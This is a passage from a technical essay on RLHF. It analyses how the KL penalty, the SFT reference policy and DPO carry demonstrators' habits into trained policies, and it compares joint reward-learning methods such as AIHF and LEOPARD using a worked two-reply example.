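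Designers usually choose $\beta$ for other reasons. A weak penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model, as the summarization project found, and it also reduces variety. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51% majority among raters. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so even that slim majority would decide every reply. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent this loss of variety, and it "must be carefully tuned to prevent degeneracy". But $\beta$ also controls how much the demonstrators' habits count, and a value that suits the reward model's reliability and the desired variety may be wrong for that purpose.

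The values of $\beta$ in use vary widely. Xiao and colleagues tested 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with a reward learned from comparisons. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 0 and 0.01, but for mathematics, code and logic tasks where a program checks the answers, so there is less danger of the policy exploiting a flawed reward model. These numbers are hard to compare because only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If the two-reply example used $\beta = 0.1$ with its reward gap of 2, the optimal policy would give the full reply almost every time, so the optimum would no longer show the conflict. The argument about the starting policy is therefore strongest for designs that need a substantial penalty.

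Even a well-chosen $\beta$ is a single value for every prompt, while the strength of the demonstrators' habits varies between prompts. At $\beta = 0.5$, the full reply in the example has a probability of 86%. On another question with the same reward gap, where demonstrators wrote briefly 99% of the time, its probability would be only 36%. The raters' opinion is the same in both cases, but the brief reply becomes the more likely one on the second question because demonstrators chose it more consistently there.

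Coverage, meaning how much probability the starting policy gives to the behaviors that the reward would rate best, sets the difficulty. If the SFT model wrote the full reply once in a million times, $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.15 before the two replies tied. A response with no probability at all under the SFT model would stay at zero whatever its reward, although language models rarely assign an exact zero. (How far actual training can move from a poor start is a separate matter.)

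A designer can also replace the reference policy during training. If a second round uses the first round's policy as its reference, the formula applies twice and the reward's weight doubles. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.5$, so the full reply reaches 86%. Each round weakens the demonstrators' influence, but it also leaves the policy more exposed to errors in the reward model unless new comparisons keep that model accurate.

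### When demonstrations make a good prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a description of how training should work. In Bayesian inference, a person starts with a prior, a distribution expressing their beliefs before seeing the evidence, and multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the evidence to get the posterior. Here the starting model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The starting model is meant to influence the result, because without it the optimum would be a model that repeats its highest-scoring text.

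They define $O$ as the event that a response is acceptable and set its probability to $P(O\mid y) = \exp(r(y))$, which is a valid probability because they assume that all rewards are zero or negative. Bayes' rule then gives $P(y\mid O) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp(r(y))$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the KL optimum with $\beta = 1$. For instance, if the reward were the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior would be the starting model's distribution over text, given that the text is inoffensive. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, similarly treat KL-penalized training as conditioning a model that predicts text, though they are unsure how well this describes models trained on human feedback.

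The Bayesian reading gives a good reason to have a prior, but less reason to use this one or to give it any particular weight. Korbak and colleagues mostly discuss pretrained models and acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

Demonstrations are a good prior only if how often people write a reply reflects how good it is. The previous section split the demonstrators' log-odds of 2.2 into a judgment of quality and a habit $b$, and argued that the role split avoids having to estimate $b$. That is true of the reward, but the KL penalty uses the whole 2.2, so it treats the habit as if it were evidence of quality. Suppose $b = 4.2$, so that demonstrators agree with raters that the full reply is better by 2 but write briefly anyway. Combining the reward with a prior that excludes the habit would give the full reply 98% at $\beta = 1$. Combining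 it with the SFT model's prior gives that reply only 45%.

But if the raters are mistaking length for quality, and the demonstrators stopped after a sentence because nothing more needed saying, the pull toward brevity corrects the reward. The prior is most useful when the demonstrators know something that the raters miss, and most harmful when the demonstrators lack skill or act out of habit. If both groups share a misconception, multiplying their opinions counts it twice. The table of percentages does not show which case applies, so without other information, 45% is a compromise and not obviously a mistake.

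A good prior should also be less certain where there are fewer demonstrations, but imitation does not guarantee this. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines policies that draw their actions from a bell curve. Far from the demonstrated situations, the cloned policy's curve can become extremely narrow, which makes the KL penalty grow without limit. The policy being trained is then penalized most for changing its behavior where the demonstrators gave the least guidance.

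Collecting more comparisons doesn't weaken this prior, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference a person with a mistaken belief about a coin corrects it after enough tosses. More comparisons make the estimate of the reward gap more precise, but the gap stays at about 2, so with $\beta = 1$ the full reply gets 45% with either a thousand comparisons or a million.

Xiao and colleagues call the same influence an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They hold that a model should give each reply in proportion to how often people prefer it, so the full reply should have a probability of 88%. At $\beta = 1$ this happens only if the reference policy gives both replies equal probability, and SFT gives no reason to expect that.

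They propose using the reference policy to identify sensible text but not to choose between sensible responses. The usual penalty applies only to responses whose probability under the reference policy is below a threshold. Those above it receive an entropy bonus instead. With a threshold under 10%, both replies in the example are exempt from the penalty, and the full reply gets its 88%. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at $\beta = 1$, this method reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its own text, rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The experiment supports the claim that the reference policy distorts preferences, but doesn't show that its influence can be removed without drawbacks.

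Part of the measured distortion may come from length. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to the same prompt, the reference model often gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suggest that differences in length could explain this, because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which makes any exact wording of a long text very unlikely. A model can still write long replies often, because there are many ways to word one. The two-reply example avoids this problem if "brief" and "full" each stand for all replies of that kind.

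### What a rising SFT loss shows

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) go further and claim that the two stages cannot be separated. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns what happens to the SFT loss when reinforcement learning follows SFT.

The theorem assumes that the SFT model matches the demonstrators' distribution perfectly, that it serves as the reference policy, and that reinforcement learning reaches the exact KL optimum. It also assumes that both stages draw their prompts from the same distribution and that rewards are bounded. Under these conditions, the SFT loss changes by

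$$C(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demo}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The proof starts by substituting the logarithm of $\pi^*$ into the SFT loss, which gives the expression above. The SFT model matches the demonstrators, so $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over their responses. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $\log Z(x)$ is at least the average of $r/\beta$.

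In the two-reply example at $\beta = 1$, $Z = 0.9 + 0.1e^2 \approx 1.64$, so $\log Z \approx 0.49$. The demonstrators' average reward is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The loss therefore rises by about 0.29 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), from 0.33 to 0.62. At $\beta = 0.5$ the rise is 1.45 nats, and at $\beta = 2$ it is 0.06.

The proof shows that the SFT loss cannot fall. Niu and colleagues also correctly claim that it must rise whenever reinforcement learning achieves a real gain in reward, because the two sides of Jensen's inequality are equal only if every response the demonstrators might write has the same reward. But this result is less surprising than it sounds, because the theorem starts from the policy with the lowest possible SFT loss, so any movement away from it raises the loss. $C(\beta)$ is the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the SFT model.

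The loss can therefore rise even when demonstrators and raters agree about which reply is better. If the raters in the example favored the brief reply, as the demonstrators do, the policy at $\beta = 1$ would write it 98.5% of the time instead of 90%. The SFT loss would still rise by 0.11 nats, because the policy would be worse at predicting the occasional full reply.

The theorem also depends heavily on the SFT model matching its data. Suppose demonstrators give a good answer 90% of the time but the SFT model does so only 60% of the time, and raters' comparisons give the good answer a reward 2 points higher. At $\beta = 1$, reinforcement learning raises the model's share of good answers to 92% and lowers the SFT loss by 0.22 nats. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve the imitation when demonstrations and comparisons agree and SFT has not fully fit the demonstrations.

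Niu and colleagues tested the theorem with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a dataset of 10,657 English sentences that linguistics publications label as grammatical or ungrammatical. They fine-tuned the model on the correct labels for two passes, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 otherwise. The loss on held-out SFT data jumped when reinforcement learning began and eventually exceeded the model's loss before any fine-tuning.

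They consider this consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The reward is based on the same labels as the demonstrations, so every demonstrated answer should earn +1. Under the KL optimum, a response with the highest available reward cannot lose probability. The loss should therefore have stayed the same if the SFT model matched its data perfectly, and fallen if it made mistakes.

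Something outside the theorem must have caused the rise. One possibility is the reward's strict formatting requirement. Niu and colleagues note that SFT models could receive −1 for a correct label in a slightly different format. Reinforcement learning might also have made the model overconfident in its incorrect labels for held-out sentences. Both would be side effects of the second stage rather than disagreements about what people want.

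Their second theorem reverses the order. If reinforcement learning has found a policy that maximizes the reward, and SFT then moves the model away from it by at least some minimum amount, the reward falls. This again follows almost directly from starting at an optimum. In the matching experiment, the original model labeled about 69% of sentences correctly, compared with about 67% after reinforcement learning and then SFT. Training on correct labels would not usually leave accuracy below where it started, so the drop suggests a problem with the training setup as well as any mismatch between objectives. The theorem has some relevance to pipelines that return to imitation after reinforcement learning, but the role split puts SFT first.

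Niu and colleagues conclude that practitioners should treat the two stages as one joint optimization problem. That would follow if matching the demonstrators were still a goal in the second stage. Under the role split it isn't, unless the designer adds a permanent imitation loss, and a policy that improves on its demonstrators has to stop predicting them well. The optimum is stronger evidence of a returning conflict than the model's forgetting is, because it shows that some of the demonstrators' preference survives training.

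### Which pairs raters see and where the reward model starts

Demonstrations can affect the reward even before the KL penalty applies. In the standard procedure, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the SFT model produces both responses in each pair. In the two-reply example, if the responses are sampled independently, 81% of pairs contain two brief replies, 1% contain two full replies, and 18% contain one of each. Only the mixed pairs provide information about which kind of reply people prefer.

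The chance of seeing both kinds of reply rises to 34% with four samples and 61% with nine, the largest group that InstructGPT's labelers ranked. But if the SFT model wrote the full reply only once in 10,000 times, even a group of nine would include it less than 0.1% of the time.

This route is weaker than the KL penalty because it affects the amount of evidence, not which reply the evidence favors. Raters who see a mixed pair still choose the full reply 88% of the time, so with enough pairs the learned reward gap is 2. The serious problem is with responses that the SFT model never produces. The reward model has to extrapolate their scores from other text, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from producing them. Designers can reduce the problem by including responses from other sources, such as the human-written summaries in the summarization project, or by collecting new comparisons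 as the policy changes.

The conflict can also return through the reward model's starting weights, if they come from an SFT model as InstructGPT's did. The reward model still has to learn its scores from comparisons, but it starts with a way of representing text that training on demonstrations has shaped. If that training taught the network to ignore a distinction, such as whether a reply mentions an exception to a rule, the reward model may need more comparisons to learn it.

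With plenty of comparisons on similar prompts, the reward model's starting weights should matter little. They matter more for unfamiliar responses, where the comparisons don't determine the score. Starting from the SFT model could also help, because a network that has learned what demonstrators typically write may be better at detecting departures from it. The reward model need not share its starting weights with the policy. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, point out that InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, so the reward model could not have been a copy of that policy's SFT model. This is the most speculative of the routes, and a designer can largely avoid it by starting the reward model from pretrained weights.

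### Direct preference optimization keeps the reference policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) might seem to avoid the problem, since it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but its loss comes from the same KL optimum. Solving that optimum for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the loss for one comparison is

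$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The policy learns how much to raise or lower each response's probability relative to the SFT model. Shi and colleagues show that DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same optimum if both the policy and the reward model are flexible enough to represent the right answer. Otherwise either method can do better, depending on which of the two isn't flexible enough.

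Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the shared optimum directly in terms of what raters choose:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the proportion of raters who prefer $y_w$. With $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\beta = 1$, the full reply again gets 45%. Another of their results shows how far DPO would have to go to reverse the SFT model's preference. At $\beta = 1$, the policy's implicit reward would have to predict that raters choose the full reply more than 90% of the time, but they choose it only 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a predicted 55% would be enough.

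Chen and colleagues then trained three models with DPO and checked whether they gave the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. At its lowest validation loss, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked incorrectly. In a separate test, public models trained on preferences ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, although the formula put their typical ideal accuracy at 93% to 99%. Training that stops well short of the optimum therefore causes most of this failure, so the reference policy's influence can be much stronger in practice than the formula implies.

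These figures overstate the practical problem, because the preferred response is often longer and longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length brings the public models' accuracy to 53% or 54%, still close to chance. A model that ranks responses wrongly can still write well. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a test of quality, and they found that late in training the win rate fell even as ranking accuracy rose. They suspect that moving too far from the reference policy damages the general writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

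DPO also ties the reward more closely to the demonstrations than a separate reward model does. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, so the implicit reward starts at zero for every response and has to be learned within the SFT model's own network. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that this reward is poorly calibrated for responses to which the reference policy assigns very low probability, and undefined for those to which it assigns zero probability.

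Methods such as SimPO and ORPO leave the reference policy out of the loss. This removes the explicit pull toward the demonstrators and some of the protection against drifting into bad text. But training still starts from some policy, and the model can stay close to that policy even without a penalty for moving away.

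## The case for letting demonstrations inform the reward

If demonstrations influence the trained policy whatever the designer intends, the designer could stop trying to keep them out of the reward. Supporters of joint reward learning argue that separating the two roles wastes evidence, because what people choose to write reveals something about what they value. Li and colleagues point out that a reward fitted only to comparisons ignores this information. The loss matters most when comparisons are scarce and the reward model is therefore inaccurate. Demonstrations also typically cost more than comparisons, as Zeng and colleagues note in their 2026 tutorial, so using them only to start the policy seems wasteful.

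### How AIHF fits one reward to both

Li and colleagues call their method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It has two levels. The lower one is the familiar KL-penalized training, which finds the best policy $\pi_\theta$ for any reward $r_\theta$, with a penalty for departing from a base policy $\pi_0$ that the designer chooses. The upper level adjusts $\theta$, the numbers inside the reward model, to maximize the weighted fit to both kinds of data described earlier:

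$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comps}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The reward completely determines the policy here, so the only way to predict the demonstrations better is to change the reward.

When $w_1 = 0$, the upper level uses only comparisons, which recovers the role split if the designer also chooses the SFT model as $\pi_0$.

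Fitting the demonstrations seems to require a sum over every possible response, which was the main practical difficulty with treating a demonstration as a choice. AIHF avoids that sum because the logarithm of the KL optimum has a simple gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

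This raises the score of what the demonstrators wrote and lowers the score of what the policy writes. The two averages cancel once the policy writes as the demonstrators do. Estimating them takes only samples from the policy, not a list of all responses.

The formula assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward, but ensuring this at every step takes too much computation. Li and colleagues instead alternate between improving the policy with reinforcement learning and updating the reward using samples from the improved policy. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, this procedure approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, although a better fit may exist elsewhere.

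### Adding two rewards or averaging two policies

To explain why AIHF might beat the staged pipeline, Li and colleagues analyze a simple case with a short list of possible responses. The staged pipeline, as the KL optimum showed, adds the SFT model's log-probabilities to the comparison reward as if they were a second reward, and so multiplies the two sets of odds. AIHF instead averages two policies, one fitted to each kind of data. With two possible responses, a uniform base policy, $\beta = 1$ and equal weight on every piece of data, the average is

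$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(y) = \frac{n_D\,p_D(y) + n_C\,p_C(y)}{n_D + n_C},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, $p_D(y)$ is the share of demonstrations that show response $y$, and $p_C(y)$ is the share of comparisons it wins.

The average weights each source by how much data it has. In one example from the paper, two responses are equally good and 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, but ten comparisons happen to come out 6 to 4. The staged pipeline gives the response that won six comparisons 60%, as though the ten comparisons were exact. AIHF gives it $56/110$, or about 51%. If instead ten demonstrations split 6 to 4 and 100 comparisons split evenly, the staged pipeline again gives 60% and AIHF 51%.

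This argument assumes that demonstrators and raters share one true reward, in which case more data brings the average closer to it. If their rewards differ, more data makes the average a more precise estimate of a reward that neither group wants.

The example doesn't show another difference between the methods, because its two responses are equally good. Suppose that demonstrators and raters both favor one response 70% of the time. The staged pipeline multiplies the two sets of odds and gives that response a probability of 84%, while AIHF gives it 70%. AIHF reproduces people's choices more faithfully, but a designer who only wants the better response might prefer the staged pipeline.

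The analysis also gives the staged pipeline less flexibility than it has in practice. Li and colleagues use the same $\beta$ in the model of the raters and in the KL penalty, so it cancels out and the comparisons always have weight 1. Designers usually fit the reward first and then choose $\beta$ separately, so they can give the comparisons more weight.

### The two replies under a joint reward

In the two-reply example, demonstrators write the full reply 10% of the time, and raters prefer it 88% of the time. With a uniform base policy and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the following results for 100 demonstrations and a growing number of comparisons.

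| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Reward gap in favor of the full reply | Full reply's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −1.58 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | −0.04 | 49% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.44 | 81% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.92 | 87% |

With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, the joint fit settles on a 49% share for the full reply, midway between the 10% that the demonstrations pull toward and the 88% that the comparisons pull toward. The role split at $\beta = 1$ gave a similar 45%, but that share stayed the same however many comparisons the designer collected. Under the joint fit, the demonstrators' influence fades as comparisons accumulate, as a prior's influence normally does.

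The joint fit also makes the conflict visible. The fitted reward predicts 49% for both sources, but the data show 10% in one and 88% in the other. No random error in samples of 100 would explain misses that large, so a designer who checks the fit will see that a single reward cannot account for both. In the role split, the SFT model fits the demonstrations and the reward model fits the comparisons, so neither check reveals a problem. (A designer using the role split could still find the conflict by scoring the demonstrations with the reward model.)

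But making the conflict visible does not resolve it sensibly. The full reply moves from 49% to 81% because somebody collected 900 more comparisons, and that change does not show which group is right.

The base policy matters as much as the counts. Suppose the designer uses the SFT model as $\pi_0$, so that the base already writes the full reply 10% of the time. This base predicts the demonstrations perfectly without a reward, and any reward gap makes that prediction worse, so the demonstrations pull the gap toward zero. With 100 of each kind of data, the gap is about 1.05 and the policy writes the full reply 24% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons the share rises to 39%, and no number of comparisons raises it above 45%. Joint learning on top of an SFT base gives the demonstrators more influence than the role split does, because their habit enters through both the base and the reward. This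 case is closer than the uniform one to the language-model experiments, which start from SFT models.

### AIHF on language models and simulated robots

Li and colleagues first tested AIHF on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two replies written by a language model. They took 10,000 of the chosen replies as demonstrations and used other pairs as comparisons. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the trained models' replies. With 5,000 comparisons, the 1-billion-parameter policy scored 1.17 under AIHF and 0.71 under the staged pipeline. With 10,000, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. These are averages over three runs, and the differences are large compared with the reported spread.

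Doubling the comparisons improved the staged pipeline by 0.19 but AIHF by only 0.02, which fits the claim that demonstrations can make up for missing comparisons. But these demonstrations were replies that raters had picked as winners, so they could hardly conflict with the raters' preferences. Each one also came with a losing reply that the researchers discarded. A staged-pipeline baseline that kept those 10,000 pairs as extra comparisons would have shown whether AIHF benefits from the demonstrations themselves or just from more of the raters' judgments.

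The larger test used about 208,000 demonstrations, 61,000 comparisons, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT. The standard form of AIHF was too demanding for the researchers' hardware, so they replaced its reinforcement learning step. The policy wrote several replies to each prompt, the reward model identified the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair with DPO.

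Across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics, AIHF averaged 64.8%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary DPO and 59.5% for the model before this training. The lead over DPO is modest and is reported without error bars. These benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so they don't directly measure whether people prefer the model's replies.

RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, gives more direct evidence. AIHF's reward model averaged 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for one fitted to comparisons alone. All of the improvement came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy barely changed on safety and fell by about a point in both chat categories. Demonstrations seem to have helped where a correct solution contains information that a comparison leaves out. They did not help the reward model judge conversation,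 where habits of style would matter most.

In three simulated robot tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), Li and colleagues generated all the data with an agent trained on the true reward. Its best versions produced 10,000 demonstrations, and its poor and mediocre versions produced 20,000 comparisons. In HalfCheetah, the demonstrations scored about 11,600 on the true reward, the preferred behavior in the comparisons about 9,400, and the rejected behavior about 7,200. AIHF started from a random policy and still outperformed the staged pipeline, which started from a behavioral clone of the demonstrations and improved little on it.

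The comparisons in this test contained no expert behavior, so a reward fitted to them alone had to extrapolate beyond the middling versions. A joint reward was also fitted to expert demonstrations. That is an advantage when raters see only weak attempts, but a designer can also address the problem by collecting new comparisons as the policy improves, as the Llama 2 researchers did. A further experiment, on writing positive movie reviews, used the same kind of data, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, AIHF's reward scored the policy's own reviews much as the classifier did, but the staged pipeline's reward did not.

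### Demonstrations as a first estimate of the reward

Robotics researchers had combined the two kinds of data before AIHF. *Learning reward functions by integrating human demonstrations and preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2022) use demonstrations to form a prior over possible rewards. For instance, if a person demonstrates moving a robot arm around an obstacle, rewards that favor collisions become unlikely. The robot then asks the person to compare pairs of movements, and the answers narrow down the remaining rewards.

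In exact Bayesian inference, the order of the data doesn't matter, so multiplying a prior from demonstrations by the likelihood of the comparisons gives the same posterior as fitting both at once. The practical benefit of starting with demonstrations is that they help the robot choose informative questions. Li and colleagues object that these methods need rewards that are linear in hand-picked features, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and that asking people new questions during training is expensive.

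The order of training matters when the reward is a neural network. Brown and colleagues warn that training it on demonstrations and then on comparisons may erase information that only the demonstrations contain.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, learn the reward from demonstrations alone. They look for the reward whose KL-optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable, which amounts to keeping only the demonstration term of AIHF. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on dialogue, and report that ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the results to those of SFT. The new models also compared favorably with those trained by SPIN, which applies DPO to pairs in which the demonstration is always treated as better than the model's own reply. They also report that the learned reward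 could assess the quality of responses in comparison data that it had not seen in training.

That last finding is the most direct support for the claim that demonstrations contain information about preferences. But its meaning depends on the reference policy, which in this method is usually the SFT model. The reward measures how the demonstrators differ from the reference policy, so if the SFT model matches them perfectly, the best-fitting reward is the same for every response. If the SFT model writes worse than the demonstrators, the reward will often agree with quality. But in the two-reply example, a perfect SFT copy would lead to no preference between the replies, and a uniform base would lead to a reward predicting that the brief reply wins 90% of comparisons, when it wins only 12%.

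### Ranking demonstrations above the agent

Brown and colleagues make a simpler assumption about demonstrations in LEOPARD, short for Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations. They don't treat a demonstration as the best of everything the person could have done. They assume only that it is better than what the agent has done so far. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a recorded run $\tau$, the probability of choosing the demonstration $\tau_d$ over the agent's runs is

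$$P(\tau_d) = \frac{\exp(\kappa R(\tau_d))}{\exp(\kappa R(\tau_d)) + \sum_{\tau\,\in\,\text{agent}}\exp(\kappa R(\tau))}.$$

The sum runs over recorded behavior, so the learner can compute it directly. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, the sum for each better one also includes the worse ones. LEOPARD can also use examples of what not to do, which it ranks below the agent's runs. It models comparisons in the usual Bradley–Terry form and alternates between updating the reward and improving the agent.

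Brown and colleagues use three behaviors to show why each demonstration has to beat the agent's runs separately. Suppose the agent currently does A, and the demonstrations show B, which is better, and C, which is best. A method that only required the demonstrations to beat the agent as a group could give C a high reward and B a very low one, below A's. If the agent had to pass through B to reach C, it would stay at A. LEOPARD's fit makes this much less likely because it penalizes any reward that puts a demonstration below the agent's behavior.

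The tests covered four simulated tasks: controlling legged robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and reaching a goal without falling (Cliff Walking). One baseline was adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), which also learns from both demonstrations and comparisons. The other used DeepIRL to fit a neural-network reward to demonstrations, then refined that reward with comparisons. Each method ran on each task with 16 different random seeds. The table shows the average final score and its standard error, using each baseline's best setting on each task.

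| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | DeepIRL, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 ± 386 | 25 ± 226 | 1,540 ± 374 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 ± 116 | −172 ± 74 | 1 ± 163 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 ± 50 | −684 ± 32 | −1,720 ± 548 |
| Ant | 2,630 ± 322 | 150 ± 131 | −766 ± 216 |

LEOPARD clearly outperformed the baselines on every task. The Cliff Walking figures leave out runs with extremely low scores, including two of LEOPARD's 16 and between one and seven of the 16 for each setting of the DeepIRL sequence. LEOPARD also had some advantage because it received rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines could not use, and because Brown and colleagues chose the amount of feedback by finding how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well.

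More importantly, both baselines learn a reward from demonstrations, so the experiment only compares ways of doing that. It cannot show whether using demonstrations this way is better than the role split, which clones the demonstrations and learns the reward only from comparisons.

The results support the warning about forgetting. On Ant, DeepIRL scored 1,780 with demonstrations alone but −766 when comparisons followed. The mixed condition had half as many demonstrations, which may explain some of the drop but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

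Combining the two sources was not always best for LEOPARD either. On Half Cheetah, the combination scored 5,650, compared with 5,020 for demonstrations alone and 4,960 for comparisons alone. On Ant, demonstrations alone scored 3,000 and the combination scored 2,630. The standard errors are too large to be confident in either ordering. Demonstrations alone also did better on Lunar Lander, while the combination did better on Cliff Walking. The mixed runs had half of each type of feedback, so these results concern how to divide a fixed amount of feedback. Brown and colleagues conclude that no mixture was clearly best, but that demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well.

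LEOPARD's assumption becomes doubtful once the agent is as good as the demonstrator. LEOPARD still ranks every demonstration above everything the agent does, and raters only compare the agent's behaviors with each other, so they can never judge the agent better than a demonstration. In the two-reply example, LEOPARD would rank a demonstrated brief reply above a full reply from the agent, although raters choose the full one 88% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues used a similar automatic ranking in their Atari experiments.

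### Mistakes, weights and simulated teachers

Critics' first objection to joint learning is that it puts the demonstrators' mistakes into the reward. With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, the joint reward in the example ranks the brief reply slightly above the full one. The role split's reward still scores the full reply 2 higher than the brief one, even when the KL penalty stops the policy from following that ranking. A mistaken reward can also do damage beyond one policy, because designers may use it to filter data or train other models.

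Supporters can reply that the mistakes reach the policy under either design, and that a joint fit at least lets enough comparisons outweigh them. Supporters can also model the mistakes. Demonstrations alone cannot separate the habit of brevity $b$ from the reward gap, but comparisons show that the gap is 2, and subtracting it gives $b = 4.2$.

If the habit is equally strong on other questions, the designer can correct for it on those questions too. Suppose that demonstrators split evenly between brief and full replies on a new question that no rater has seen. After the correction, the full reply is better by 4.2, because something about this question made people overcome their habit half the time. Without the correction, the two replies would seem equally good. Demonstrations can therefore provide information about the reward where no comparisons exist, and the role split cannot use that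 information.

The correction requires a stable habit. If $b$ can take a different value on every question, the demonstrations fit any reward equally well, and only the comparisons determine the reward. The designer's assumptions about demonstrators therefore limit how much joint learning can gain from demonstrations.

A second objection is that somebody has to choose the weight $w_1$. Li and colleagues say it reflects the relative amounts of data, but those amounts depend on budgets and have little to do with who is right. Asking the same demonstrators for twice as many brief replies would give them more influence without giving us more reason to trust them.

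The role split also weights demonstrations against comparisons, through $\beta$, but $\beta$ serves other purposes too, while a joint method has a separate setting for this weight. In the example with a uniform base, reducing $w_1$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the full reply from 49% to 81%, exactly as 900 more comparisons would.

Li and colleagues varied $w_1$, the weight on demonstrations, in a simpler form of their method that adds an imitation term to DPO's loss and has no separate reward model. The benchmark average rose slightly as the weight fell, from 63.5% at 0.01 to 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. These weights are less extreme than they look, because the log-probability of a long reply is a sum over hundreds of tokens, while a comparison contributes a single term.

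Tuning $w_1$ on new data still requires the designer to judge which source to trust, because the result depends on whether the test uses comparisons or demonstrations. Picking the value that best predicts new comparisons will push $w_1$ toward zero if the two sources really conflict, while picking the value that best predicts new demonstrations will make $w_1$ rise without limit.

The third objection is that much of the evidence comes from simulated teachers. In the robot tasks, the movie reviews and all of LEOPARD's tests, a program produced both kinds of feedback from a known reward. LEOPARD's simulated raters made random errors according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also used to interpret their comparisons. Human raters, by contrast, can share a consistent bias, and human demonstrators can have habits.

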